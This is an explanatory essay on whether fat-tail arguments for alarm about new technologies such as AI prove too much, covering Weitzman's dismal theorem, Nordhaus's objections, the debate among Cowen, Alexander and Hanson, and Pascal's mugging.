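# Whether fat-tail arguments for alarm apply to every new technology

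## The fat-tail argument and the charge that it proves too much

A fat-tail argument is an argument for caution based on extreme outcomes rather than typical ones. Proponents hold that when nobody knows how bad the worst results of something new might be, those results should outweigh everything else in the decision. Economists have made this argument about climate change, and other writers now make it about artificial intelligence (AI), where the feared extreme is human extinction. Critics answer that every new technology has unknown worst results, so the same reasoning would have justified alarm about the printing press. If they are right, the argument cannot be used to identify which technologies deserve alarm. A narrower version might still hold if AI or an engineered microbe has some feature that the printing press lacked.

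### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme values. A tail is thin when the probability of extremes falls exponentially or faster, as in the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. It is fat (some authors write "heavy" or "long") when that probability falls more slowly. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance of a harm larger than x falls as x to the power of minus a. A lower a, called the tail index, means a fatter tail.

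With an index of 2, doubling the size of a harm cuts its probability to a quarter, whatever the starting size. Under a normal curve, each doubling cuts the probability by a larger factor than the one before. Both curves in the table start at a 16% chance of a harm above size 1. For the normal curve, size is the number of standard deviations above the average.

| Harm larger than | Power law, index 2 | Normal curve |
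|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.003% |
| 8 | 0.25% | about 6 in 10 million billion |

The curves are close enough at size 2 that they would be hard to tell apart from a few dozen observations, but at size 8 they differ by a factor of about four trillion. Experience of ordinary mishaps can therefore be a poor guide to which kind of tail one faces.

The difference matters because of expected harm, the probability-weighted average of all possible harms. Under a pure power law of index 2, the worst 1% of events supply 10% of the expected harm. At an index of 1.1 they supply about two-thirds of it, and at 1 or below the expected harm is infinite. The textbook section *Tail Events and Black Swans*, from AI Safety Book, has students compare shark attacks with wildfires. A shark attack injures at most a few swimmers, while a fire that has burned a thousand hectares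 may go on to burn a hundred thousand.

Fixing problems as they arise does little about a tail of the second kind. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes an imaginary fire insurer whose expected loss is infinite. The company learns from its claims and eliminates 95% of fires, but its expected loss is still infinite because the giant fires have different causes from the common ones. It has also eliminated most of the medium-sized fires that used to serve as warnings.

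### The unknown-tail argument

Foresters have records of wildfires. Nobody has records of technologies that ended civilisation, so the argument for alarm about a new technology has to start from ignorance of the tail. It runs like this, with T standing for the technology:

1. Nobody can bound the worst outcomes of T, in size or in probability.
2. Where nobody can bound the extremes, a decision-maker should assume a fat tail.
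3. Under a sufficiently fat tail with no low ceiling, the extremes supply most of the expected harm.
4. Decisions should follow expected harm.
5. So the worst outcomes of T should dominate the decision about T.

Only premise 1 is about the technology, and it is only a claim about a gap in human knowledge. The other premises are general claims about probability and choice, which people also dispute. Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, a result in climate economics, gives some mathematical support for the step from ignorance to a fat tail. The rule of following expected harm runs into problems when probabilities are tiny.

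Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, gives a recent and fairly full statement of the fat-tail argument as applied to AI in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture at the University of Tasmania. Leigh separates disasters from ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible. A war or a depression lowers consumption for some years before people rebuild, whereas extinction ends all consumption permanently. Leigh cites Weitzman for the point that tail risks matter greatly when uncertainty is fat-tailed and the downside is catastrophic. He adds that some of the gravest dangers may still be unidentified, just as nobody a century ago worried about nuclear weapons. Leigh concludes that when the downside is terminal, "uncertainty is a reason to place greater weight on ...", because nobody could learn from the failure.

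Looser versions of the argument are common. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, argues that people who raise concerns about AI should not bear the burden of proof, because AI's inner workings are poorly understood and insiders call the tail risks real. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came close to stating premise 1 in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) when he described the industry as "sailing in unknown waters".

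People often pair the fat-tail argument with a different economic one. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a planner weighing faster growth against the chance of an AI takeover, and find that spending to reduce the risk of doom is worthwhile even if that risk is low. Leigh reports similar work by the economist Charles Jones, in which some versions of the model justify spending 1% of GDP a year even when they place no value on future generations. These calculations start from an assumed probability of catastrophe. Anyone who defends such a probability for AI has already made a judgement about AI in particular, so a critic has to dispute that probability and cannot just object that the same argument would have applied to the printing press.

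Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) give the most careful defence of premise 1 in *Dark Speculation*. Regulators who assess a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and where to look for it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that many of the possible harms from the most advanced AI are "not only unobserved but unanticipated", and that nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has described. Their starting model adds up the losses from a random number of events, with each loss drawn from a distribution of sizes. In the simplest illustration, that distribution is exponential, so its tail is thin. An analyst would have no record of AI catastrophes with which to defend choosing either the exponential or a power law. Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters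 then price them, which they expect to temper both overreaction and complacency.

### How an argument can prove too much

A critic who objects that an argument proves too much keeps its form, changes its subject and arrives at a conclusion everyone rejects. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a simple example in Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013). If nobody may be an atheist because nobody can disprove God, then nobody may disbelieve in Bigfoot either. In the eleventh century, the monk Gaunilo objected to Anselm's proof that God exists by using the same reasoning to prove that a perfect island exists.

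In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi distinguishes three things a critic might mean by such a parallel: that the original argument has a false premise, that its premises give only inconclusive support, or that its form is invalid. The steps of the unknown-tail argument more or less follow from one another, so a critic who brings up the printing press must think that a premise is false or that the premises support the conclusion less than they seem to. The parallel does not show which premise is at fault, as a reader pointed out under Alexander's post. Another reader there noted that the objection always depends on an analogy, which may itself be bad.

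A defender can accept the wider conclusion. *One Man's Modus Ponens* discusses this kind of reply at length, in which someone keeps the premises and accepts a result that others find absurd enough to reject a premise. Here the defender would agree that unknown extremes should have dominated the decisions about printing and electricity. Some strong forms of the precautionary principle come close to this view. But refusing a technology also has unknown worst outcomes. For example, a society without some future medicine may face a plague it cannot stop. The argument would then count against both adopting a technology and refusing it, much as Pascal's wager, in Mizrahi's account, recommends belief in each of several incompatible gods.

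The defender can also reply that the argument doesn't apply to the other cases because people could put an upper bound on the harm there. This reply works well for a new liver drug given to a few thousand patients in a trial. It works less well for printing, at least without hindsight. Few people in 1450 could have said what a century of cheap pamphlets would do to Europe, though they might reasonably have ruled out human extinction.

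That last thought relies on some idea of how a catastrophe would have to come about. The remaining response is to make that idea explicit as a premise that restricts the argument to technologies of a certain kind. The premise needs its own justification, because without one the defender has only singled out the technology he or she already feared.

### Cowen, Alexander and Hanson

The best-known form of this dispute over AI dates from 2023. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era had much idea of what was coming, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023) recommends "radical agnosticism" in response to predictions of extinction, because every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is one distant possibility among many. Cowen thinks that dwelling on the subject makes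 people gloomier because destruction is much easier to describe than how a future society might work. One objection is that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. Cowen replies that staying put is not an option, since the long period of technological and geopolitical calm is ending anyway.

Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to assume that all will be well because we have no idea what will happen. If a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, not knowing what it would do should comfort nobody. Listing a hundred possible outcomes does not reduce the chance of disaster to 1%, because the outcomes are not equally likely and can be split as finely as one likes. Base rates don't settle the question either. A hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have not killed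 humanity, which suggests a rate near zero, but Alexander counters with the dozen or so times that, by his account, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor, which suggests a rate near 100%. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%.

This seems decisive against inferring safety from ignorance, but it gives much less support to inferring alarm from ignorance. The starship is frightening because the astronomers know that it is heading here and that its builders have powers far beyond ours. Alexander also suggests assigning a probability of 50% to any statement about which one is totally ignorant. Applied to the printing press, that rule would have given a 50% chance that the invention would kill everyone. Alexander adds that anyone with a different number must present a specific case. That requirement applies to people who are alarmed as much as to Cowen.

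The other side also uses aliens as an example. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that governments do not worry much about alien invasion, and that a bare forecast of an 80% chance of a landing within ten years would rightly persuade nobody. Their example differs from Alexander's in that nobody has seen a ship. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether there is comparable evidence of danger.

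Cowen's agnosticism also covers two different kinds of prediction, those about specific technical failures and those about long-run social effects. In the LessWrong discussion *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI*, one writer points out that engineers can say in advance that a particular reactor design might melt down, even though they cannot say what nuclear power will do to society over a century. If the danger from AI resembles the meltdown, the poor record of long-range social prediction is irrelevant.

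The economist Robin Hanson argues that people who fear AI are mostly recoiling from how different the future will be. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, an April 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he says that human cultures are very malleable, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon hold values foreign to ours, with or without AI, and that some may arrive early enough to live alongside us and overpower us. Hanson says people recoil when they glimpse such a future, as the public did with nuclear energy and later with human genetic engineering. He expects that a world which votes to stop AI may stop the next big change too, "and so on until progress grinds to a halt". His 2023 Quillette article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* attributes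 part of the alarm to fear of change, "inflamed by our ignorance of what future AIs might be like".

Explaining why people are afraid does not show that they are mistaken. One reader commented on the blog post that many of the people most worried about AI are enthusiastic about new technology in general. Hanson concedes that the most dramatic AI scenario differs from ordinary cultural drift, mainly because it happens faster and a single AI takes over, but he rejects the assumed speed as implausible. This shifts the disagreement from the general fear of novelty to particular claims about what AI systems could do.

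Kapoor and Narayanan have since applied the objection to policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that AI will not be the last powerful digital technology with harmful uses, so extraordinary controls justified by its unknown risks would tend to expand state power permanently. They cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which courts and officials later rolled back, and ask advocates of strict control where they would draw the line.

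### Three tests

Answering that request requires identifying something people can check before a catastrophe happens. Three demands might qualify, and each would replace part of the appeal to ignorance with a claim about the technology itself.

The mechanism test requires a causal path from the technology to the catastrophe, in steps that a sceptic can examine one at a time. Benthall (2026) applies this test to AI in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The exposure, at its largest, is every human life from some date in the next decade or so onward, but the word "AI" is too imprecise to identify the hazard.

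Under the tail-evidence test, whoever raises the alarm must show that the harm itself is fat-tailed and may not assume so because its limits are unknown. Asteroids are a case with good evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor note that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from the relation between size and frequency how often much larger ones should occur. For AI, Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) analyses conditions under which sudden jumps in a system's behaviour are associated with heavy-tailed outcomes. Perrier cautions that knowing how the parameters of AI systems are distributed does not automatically reveal how catastrophic harms are distributed.

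The propagation test is whether the harm can spread or reproduce without further human action. A virus can, but a leaking tank can release only what it holds. A harm that multiplies as it spreads can have a fat tail. If it has a one-in-four chance of doubling at each stage and otherwise stops, it reaches twice its original size with probability 1/4, four times with probability 1/16 and eight times with probability 1/64, which is the power law of index 2 again. If each stage instead adds only the original amount, with the same chance of continuing, reaching eight times the original size takes seven stages. The probability of that is about 1 in 16,000, so the tail is thin. Real epidemics run out of hosts, so the power law holds only up to a ceiling, which is the whole population for a harm that can reach everyone.

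## Climate change and the dismal theorem

The mathematical version of the unknown-tail argument comes from the economics of climate change. Most early cost-benefit studies of warming used either a central forecast of the damage or a range of forecasts with thin tails, and recommended cutting emissions gradually. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) objected that analysts may assume a thin tail only if they know the parameters of the distribution, and nobody knows them for the climate. He showed that once analysts admit this, the expected cost of catastrophe can grow without limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

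### The derivation

The theorem is about C, consumption about two centuries from now after subtracting all the damage from climate change, with today's consumption set at 1. Weitzman makes the usual assumption of constant relative risk aversion, under which an extra unit of consumption is worth C to the power of minus η, where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, a plausible value, someone whose consumption halves values an extra dollar four times as much, and someone who loses 99% of it values the dollar 10,000 times as much. Weitzman averages this marginal utility over all possible values of C and multiplies by a discount factor for impatience to find what people today should give up for one more sure unit in the future.

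The next step is to work with the logarithm of consumption, Y. If Y follows a normal curve with average μ and standard deviation s, the expected marginal utility is

exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

This is always finite but rises very fast with s. When η = 2 and μ = 0, it is 1.6 at s = 0.5, 7.4 at s = 1 and about 66 million at s = 3.

Now suppose the analyst does not know s, but has n past observations of Y and a prior, which is a weighting of the possible values of s before seeing any data. Weitzman uses a prior that falls as s to the power of minus k, so a larger k stands for stronger prior knowledge. After n observations, the weight on large values of s falls as s to the power of minus (n + k). This fall is steep if n is large, but expected marginal utility rises as the exponential of s squared, which eventually grows faster than any power of s. Expected marginal utility averaged over all values of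 s is therefore infinite, however many observations the analyst has.

The same thing happens in the distribution of Y. Averaging normal curves of different widths produces the Student-t distribution, which looks like a normal curve in the middle but has power-law tails. The table gives the chance of a fall of more than six standard deviations. In the last two rows, the analyst has to estimate both the average and the spread from the data.

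| What the analyst has | Chance of the fall |
|---|---|
| The true average and spread | about 1 in 1 billion |
| 100 observations | about 1 in 60 million |
| 10 observations | about 1 in 10,000 |

The economist John Geweke had shown in 2001 that expected utility can become infinite in this way. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) attributes the fat tail to a 1999 result by Michael Schwarz, and credits Weitzman with combining the two results and interpreting them for climate policy. The combined theorem holds for almost any distribution whose scale is unknown, not just the normal distribution, and for any utility function in which relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption shrinks.

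The infinity comes entirely from consumption levels close to zero. When Y is −9, somebody who used to consume $10,000 a year has about one dollar. Weitzman therefore sets a floor on consumption, below which society is in effect dead. He ties the floor to a parameter λ, the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own end. λ resembles the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If λ is 100 times annual consumption, the floor is 1% of today's level, and if λ is 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. The final form of the theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ does, for any given n and k.

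### Where the climate comes in

None of these steps depends on the climate. Y could be the logarithm of European consumption two centuries after Gutenberg, with earlier inventions as the observations. The steps don't require a new technology either. Geweke was writing about models of ordinary economic growth, and Weitzman had already used the same mathematics to study share prices. If the theorem by itself justified alarm, it would justify alarm about next century's economy with or without greenhouse gases.

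Weitzman describes the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle", but he restricts it to situations in which no prior knowledge limits the total damage. Most projects put only a small part of a society's wealth at risk, so the possible loss is limited even if the tail is fat. This condition excludes a new bridge or a new liver drug. It excludes a new general-purpose technology only if someone can set a limit on the damage in advance, which is also the difficulty with climate change.

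The part of Weitzman's argument specific to climate change is a set of estimates. He loosely identified the unknown s with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had put this at a likely 2°C to 4.5°C and said it could not exclude substantially higher values. Weitzman averaged the upper ends of the 22 studies behind that statement and got a 5% chance of more than 7°C and roughly a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then allowed for the carbon that warming might release from permafrost and the seabed, which raised the two temperatures to about 10°C and 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

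Physics also gives a reason to expect a long upper tail, through a kind of calculation that nobody could have done for printing. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks such as melting ice, which exposes darker water that absorbs more sunlight, raise this to 1.2/(1 − f), where f is their combined strength. A value of 0.6 for f gives 3°C, 0.8 gives 6°C and 0.9 gives 12°C, so if f is modestly higher than estimated, warming can be much higher. The climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker showed in 2007 that if uncertainty about f follows a normal curve, the tail for climate sensitivity is a power law with an index of 1, which is very fat.

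The calculation is about temperature but the theorem is about consumption, so economists use a damage function to convert degrees of warming into lost output. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, points out that in the best-known model, DICE, 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19%. That is equivalent to the economy growing by 1.9% a year instead of 2% for two centuries. Weitzman did not believe this estimate. He cites a physiological study in which warming of 11–12°C would leave more than half of today's population living in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill people within about six hours. But he accepts that fat-tailed temperatures make extreme warming matter only if the damage function is much harsher at high temperatures, and nobody has data on whether it is.

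### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built DICE, was the theorem's most prominent critic. *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009) quotes a 2009 passage in which he wrote that anyone who accepted the theorem would probably "dissolve in a sea of anxiety", because there is no end to the infinitely bad outcomes they could worry about. His objection is that the theorem proves too much. He also identified the premises he thought were at fault.

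The main example in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) is a killer asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Nordhaus finds that, under the utility function in the theorem, the world should pay whether the chance of impact is one in ten billion or one in a number with a million zeros, because utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thinks societies regard near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, and that they tolerate a tiny chance of it when prevention would be ruinously expensive. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, expected utility is finite even with a fat tail.

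He also objects that the theorem leaves out policies. It gives the value of one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption, whereas a government has to choose between courses of action. However bad the tail of possible asteroid impacts is, if no available programme could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect which programme the government picks.

Millner thinks this objection succeeds only against Weitzman's original set-up. If people could move consumption into the future with certainty, they would choose to move a finite amount, and the infinity would disappear. But cutting emissions only shifts the odds, so Millner lets policy change the temperature distribution and asks when the tail still dominates. With Roe and Baker's tail and damages that rise with the square of temperature, as in DICE, the tail dominates when η exceeds 1.5. With a steeper damage function that Weitzman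 had estimated, the threshold falls to 1.15. Both thresholds are below the value of 2 that Weitzman regards as plausible.

Nordhaus then looked at how often real economies collapse. He measured the change in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, which gave 6,543 overlapping observations. Output per head fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods and by more than half in about 1%. The largest fall, 89%, was in Liberia during its wars. Of the 25 deadliest natural disasters, only an earthquake in Iran coincided with one of the worst economic declines, and Nordhaus attributes that decline to the revolution and the oil market.

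Nordhaus fitted a power law to these declines and called its exponent, a, the Pareto parameter. The chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its earlier level is proportional to c to the power of a, so a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. Expected marginal utility is then infinite when risk aversion η is at least a. Nordhaus's formula puts the threshold at a + 1 because his algebra defines the exponent from the probability density, while his graph and estimates use the cumulative probability, whose exponent is larger by one. The last column below includes this correction.

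| Sample | Pareto parameter (± standard error) | η needed, Nordhaus's formula | η needed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declines above 15% | 4.22 ± 0.16 | 5.22 | 4.22 |
| Declines above 70% | 2.36 ± 0.75 | 3.36 | 2.36 |
| 30 largest declines over 5 to 25 years | 2.31 ± 0.43 | 3.31 | 2.31 |

Nordhaus used a round figure of 3 for the exponent and concluded that the theorem holds only if risk aversion is at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. The full sample supports his conclusion, but the largest collapses, which matter most for an argument about extremes, do not. Their threshold of about 2.4 is within the margin of error of Weitzman's value of 2.

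There are few such collapses, though. Most of them were wars, and the most extreme points all come from Liberia. The overlapping periods also make the standard errors look smaller than they are. A collapsing country can still import food and its people can still leave, which would not be true of a collapsing world. In Nordhaus's favour, a power law in consumption is only an exponential law in the logarithm of consumption, which has a much thinner tail than the Student-t distribution in the theorem, where any positive risk aversion is enough to produce the result. His data do not show a tail of the kind Weitzman derived, although sixty years of national accounts are unlikely to show one.

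### Fragility instead of infinity

In his 2011 article, Weitzman calls the infinity in the dismal theorem "a side show" and says the real issue is how much the answer depends on assumptions nobody can check. Economists can remove the infinity by capping the disutility of extinction or by cutting off the tail, but the size of the answer then depends on where they put the cap or the cut.

In an example from Weitzman's first paper, catastrophe has a probability of 0.5% and λ is 1,000. With η at 2, a society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. The share is qλ/(1 + qλ), where q is the probability. At the same probability, a λ of 100 reduces the share to 33%, and a λ of 10,000 raises it to 98%. Weitzman has no firm way to choose between these values, since λ represents the worth of civilisation or of life on Earth. But the formula is equally awkward for anyone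 who wants to use it to justify alarm. Only the product of q and λ matters, so with a large enough λ, a society should give up most of its consumption to remove a risk, however improbable.

More data can make the choice of λ matter less. Suppose that consumption can fall by at most 99%, and that a loss this large lies six standard deviations below the average. If today's marginal utility is 1, marginal utility at that floor is 10,000. With ten observations, the chance of reaching the floor is about 1 in 10,000, so the floor adds about 1 to expected marginal utility. With a hundred observations, it adds only 0.0002. If the floor is at 0.1% of consumption instead, the first figure rises to about 4 and the second falls to almost nothing. An analyst with enough data therefore doesn't need to know exactly where the floor is.

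This is the basis for Weitzman's reply to the sea-of-anxiety objection, in which he accuses Nordhaus of "guilt by association". He counts only about half a dozen threats that seriously rival climate change: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (a hypothetical form of matter), pandemics, "runaway computer systems" and nuclear proliferation. He says each may deserve its own rough estimate of the tail, but their existence is no reason to ignore climate change. He distinguishes between them by n + k, the amount of data plus the strength of prior knowledge.

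Asteroids have a high n because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and past collisions. A once-in-a-hundred-million-years impact has about a 2 in a million chance of happening over two centuries. Weitzman puts the chance of warming above 20°C in the same period at 1%, which he describes as roughly 10,000 times larger (his figures give 5,000). In his view, genetically modified crops have a high k because evolution has already tried countless mutations. Climate change has neither advantage, since releasing this much greenhouse gas this fast seems to have no precedent in the Earth's history.

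Weitzman says his judgement that climate change is the worst of the candidate risks is perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He also asks whether his principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and says he does not know the full answers to such questions. He wants analysts to decide case by case how much weight the theorem deserves. He adds that nuclear power, geoengineering and other proposed remedies for warming have bad tails of their own.

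These concessions largely support critics of the general argument without undermining the case for climate policy. The n + k rule cannot come from the theorem, which gives the same infinite limit for every finite value of n + k. That value affects the result only once someone caps the loss. Weitzman also does not explain how to measure k outside his stylised model. For a wholly new technology, n is zero because there are no observations. The probabilities in his formula then do not add up to 1, so it does not produce a probability distribution and the theorem has no implications.

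Another of Weitzman's arguments also applies too widely. He says that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because its consequences are so much worse. The arithmetic is right, since a mixture of a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution is itself fat-tailed. But the argument works almost as well if the policymaker gives the fat-tailed model a credence of only 1%, and it applies to any subject for which somebody has proposed such a model.

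His point about delay is more specific to the climate. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that people can't wait to see how bad warming gets and then quickly reverse it. According to a study Weitzman cites, about 70% of the excess over the pre-industrial level would remain a century after all emissions stopped, and about 40% after a thousand years. That is a good reason to act early even if the tail is thin.

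### Whether ignorance makes a tail fat

One premise of the unknown-tail argument is that a decision-maker should assume a fat tail when nobody can bound the extremes. Weitzman's derivation is the best support for that premise, and its fat tail comes from the prior. Observations reduce the weight on large values of s but never remove it, and far enough out the analyst's starting assumption still determines the shape of the tail. Weitzman chose a power law because it does not depend on the unit of measurement, a reasonable requirement for someone who knows nothing. Millner replies that it is unclear why the growth of consumption should have a scale parameter of this kind. He adds that maximum entropy, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives an exponential prior.

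The theorem is harder to escape than Millner suggests. The exponential prior, which Millner thinks would make the tail thin, does remove the power law. But when outcomes are normally distributed, expected marginal utility rises as the exponential of s squared, faster than the prior falls, so the average is still infinite. The average is finite only if the prior falls at least as fast as a normal curve or stops at a ceiling. However, this result is about how quickly belief in extreme values should fade, and nobody has any observations on that.

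Christopher Costello and colleagues showed in 2010 that the theorem fails if the uncertain parameter has an upper limit, but setting that limit would need outside evidence. Nordhaus proposed a limit for climate sensitivity based on an Antarctic ice core, which records about 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. Over that period carbon dioxide warmed the planet, but warming also released carbon dioxide, so simply comparing temperatures with carbon dioxide levels exaggerates how much warming the gas causes. Nordhaus treats the exaggerated figure as an upper bound and suggests cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. This bound is useful because it limits the extreme without anyone having to observe one.

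Millner describes a second limit. The higher the climate sensitivity, the longer the planet takes to reach its full warming, so in a simple model the warming possible by any given date has an upper limit even if climate sensitivity has none.

Weitzman argues that neither limit is enough, because a bounded temperature can still cause unbounded harm. Millner agrees. If consumption would fall to zero at some temperature the planet might reach, any positive probability of reaching it brings the infinity back. He remarks that under the standard damage functions, people would still be consuming at an average temperature equal to the boiling point of blood.

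Millner concludes that the theorem's real weakness is its utility function. When he substitutes one that stays finite at zero consumption, the expected values become finite too. With bounded utility, sufficiently improbable events never change the ranking of two policies. According to Millner, Robert Pindyck capped marginal utility directly and found that, depending on the cap, a fat-tailed risk could even be preferable to a thin-tailed one. These repairs still require someone to judge how bad human extinction would be, which Millner considers an ethical question that climate economists had neglected.

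The climate scientist James Annan makes a more basic objection in *Marty Weitzman* (2019). He argues that climate sensitivity is a single unknown number, and that different studies of it are not random draws from a distribution of sensitivities. Each study has its own estimate of its errors, which may have a fat tail or a thin one. The Student-t distribution instead describes the next draw from a population whose spread is estimated from earlier draws. This objection seems right, and it removes the theorem's statistical support for a fat tail in climate sensitivity. It does not affect the feedback formula, which depends on physics. There is even less to sample for a technology without precedents.

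### Learning about high climate sensitivity

Weitzman's claim that people cannot learn enough about extremes from experience can be partly tested, because estimates of climate sensitivity have changed since he wrote. In 2013 the IPCC called values above 6°C very unlikely, meaning a chance of at most 10%. In 2021 it gave a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than 5°C. Weitzman had put the chance of more than 7°C at 5%. The IPCC expressed only medium confidence in the new upper end, and some scientists dispute it. James Hansen and colleagues, for example, estimated in 2023 that sensitivity is 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C.

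The fall came mostly from combining different kinds of evidence, which the two economists had disagreed about. Nordhaus complained that Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of separate studies. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their upper limits gives a range more than fifteen times too wide, whereas pooling the data gives a narrow one. Weitzman replied that most climate scientists saw the 22 studies as different models, not as different observations from the same model. The 2021 assessment drew on work by Steven Sherwood and colleagues, who in 2020 combined the physics of feedbacks, the temperature record since the nineteenth century and evidence from ancient climates. A very high sensitivity has to be consistent with all three, so scientists could find warming of 10°C less likely without waiting to see whether it happened.

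In his 2011 article, Weitzman fitted both a power law and a normal curve to two figures, a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The table shows both kinds of curve fitted instead to a 50% chance of more than 3°C and the newer 5% chance of more than 5°C.

| Climate sensitivity above | Power law, 2011 | Normal curve, 2011 | Power law, newer range | Normal curve, newer range |
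|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 6% | 2% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million | 0.2% | 4 in 1 billion |

Under the fat-tailed curve, the probability of more than 10°C of warming has fallen to about a seventh of its earlier value. That is a large reduction for a decade of research, and it counts against the claim that we can't learn about such tails. But the probabilities from the two curves now differ by a factor of about 500,000, up from 20,000. Better knowledge of the likely range has made extreme warming less probable under both curves without showing which curve is right. The newer range also leaves out most of the permafrost and seabed carbon that Weitzman added. It covers only temperature, so the damage function, which estimates how much 6°C or 10°C would reduce consumption, remains uncertain.

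## Pascal's mugging and very small probabilities

Under the unknown-tail argument, decision-makers should act on expected harm. As Nordhaus's asteroid example showed, that can mean paying trillions of dollars to remove a risk, however improbable it is. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. If AI risk were a Pascal's mugging, a critic could dismiss it without examining any evidence about AI.

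### The mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would return ten times the sum. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the sum instead, Pascal replies that such a large payment is much less likely, and keeps his wallet.

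The mugger then claims magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal values these in strict proportion to their number, without limit. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days, which is more than the one day he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

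Pascal loses the argument when he assigns the same probability to every promise the mugger could make. While they discuss money, he lowers the probability as the promised sum grows. Once he stops doing that, the mugger can offset any probability above zero by promising a large enough reward. Every quantity in the story is finite, so the paradoxes of infinity can't explain the problem.

The name comes from *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) that explains why even a careful reasoner might make Pascal's concession. In Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior probability. But a short description can specify a gigantic number. Yudkowsky's mugger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower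 of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Writing the number takes only six characters, so including it in the threat barely lowers the prior probability. Yudkowsky worried that an AI programmed to maximise expected utility would pay the mugger, even though most people would laugh at the threat.

One reader of the post objected that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another answered that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. With a stake this large, even a tiny difference in probability is enough to make the expected value favor paying.

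### How a fat tail differs

The mugger wins because the stake grows faster than its probability shrinks. Whether a fat tail has the same property depends on its index, a. In a pure power law with a smallest loss m, the chance of a loss above x is p = (x/m)^(−a), and losses above x supply a share (x/m)^(1 − a) of the expected loss. Writing that share in terms of p gives the contribution of all events rarer than p:

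p^(1 − 1/a)

The table shows what share of the expected loss comes from events rarer than three thresholds.

| Tail index | Rarer than 1 in 100 | Rarer than 1 in a million | Rarer than 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 28% | 15% |

At a tail index of 1.5, someone who ignored every event rarer than one in a billion would miss only a thousandth of the expected loss, and would rarely decide differently. At 1.1, they would miss 15%. These events account for more than half of the expected loss only if the index is below about 1.03.

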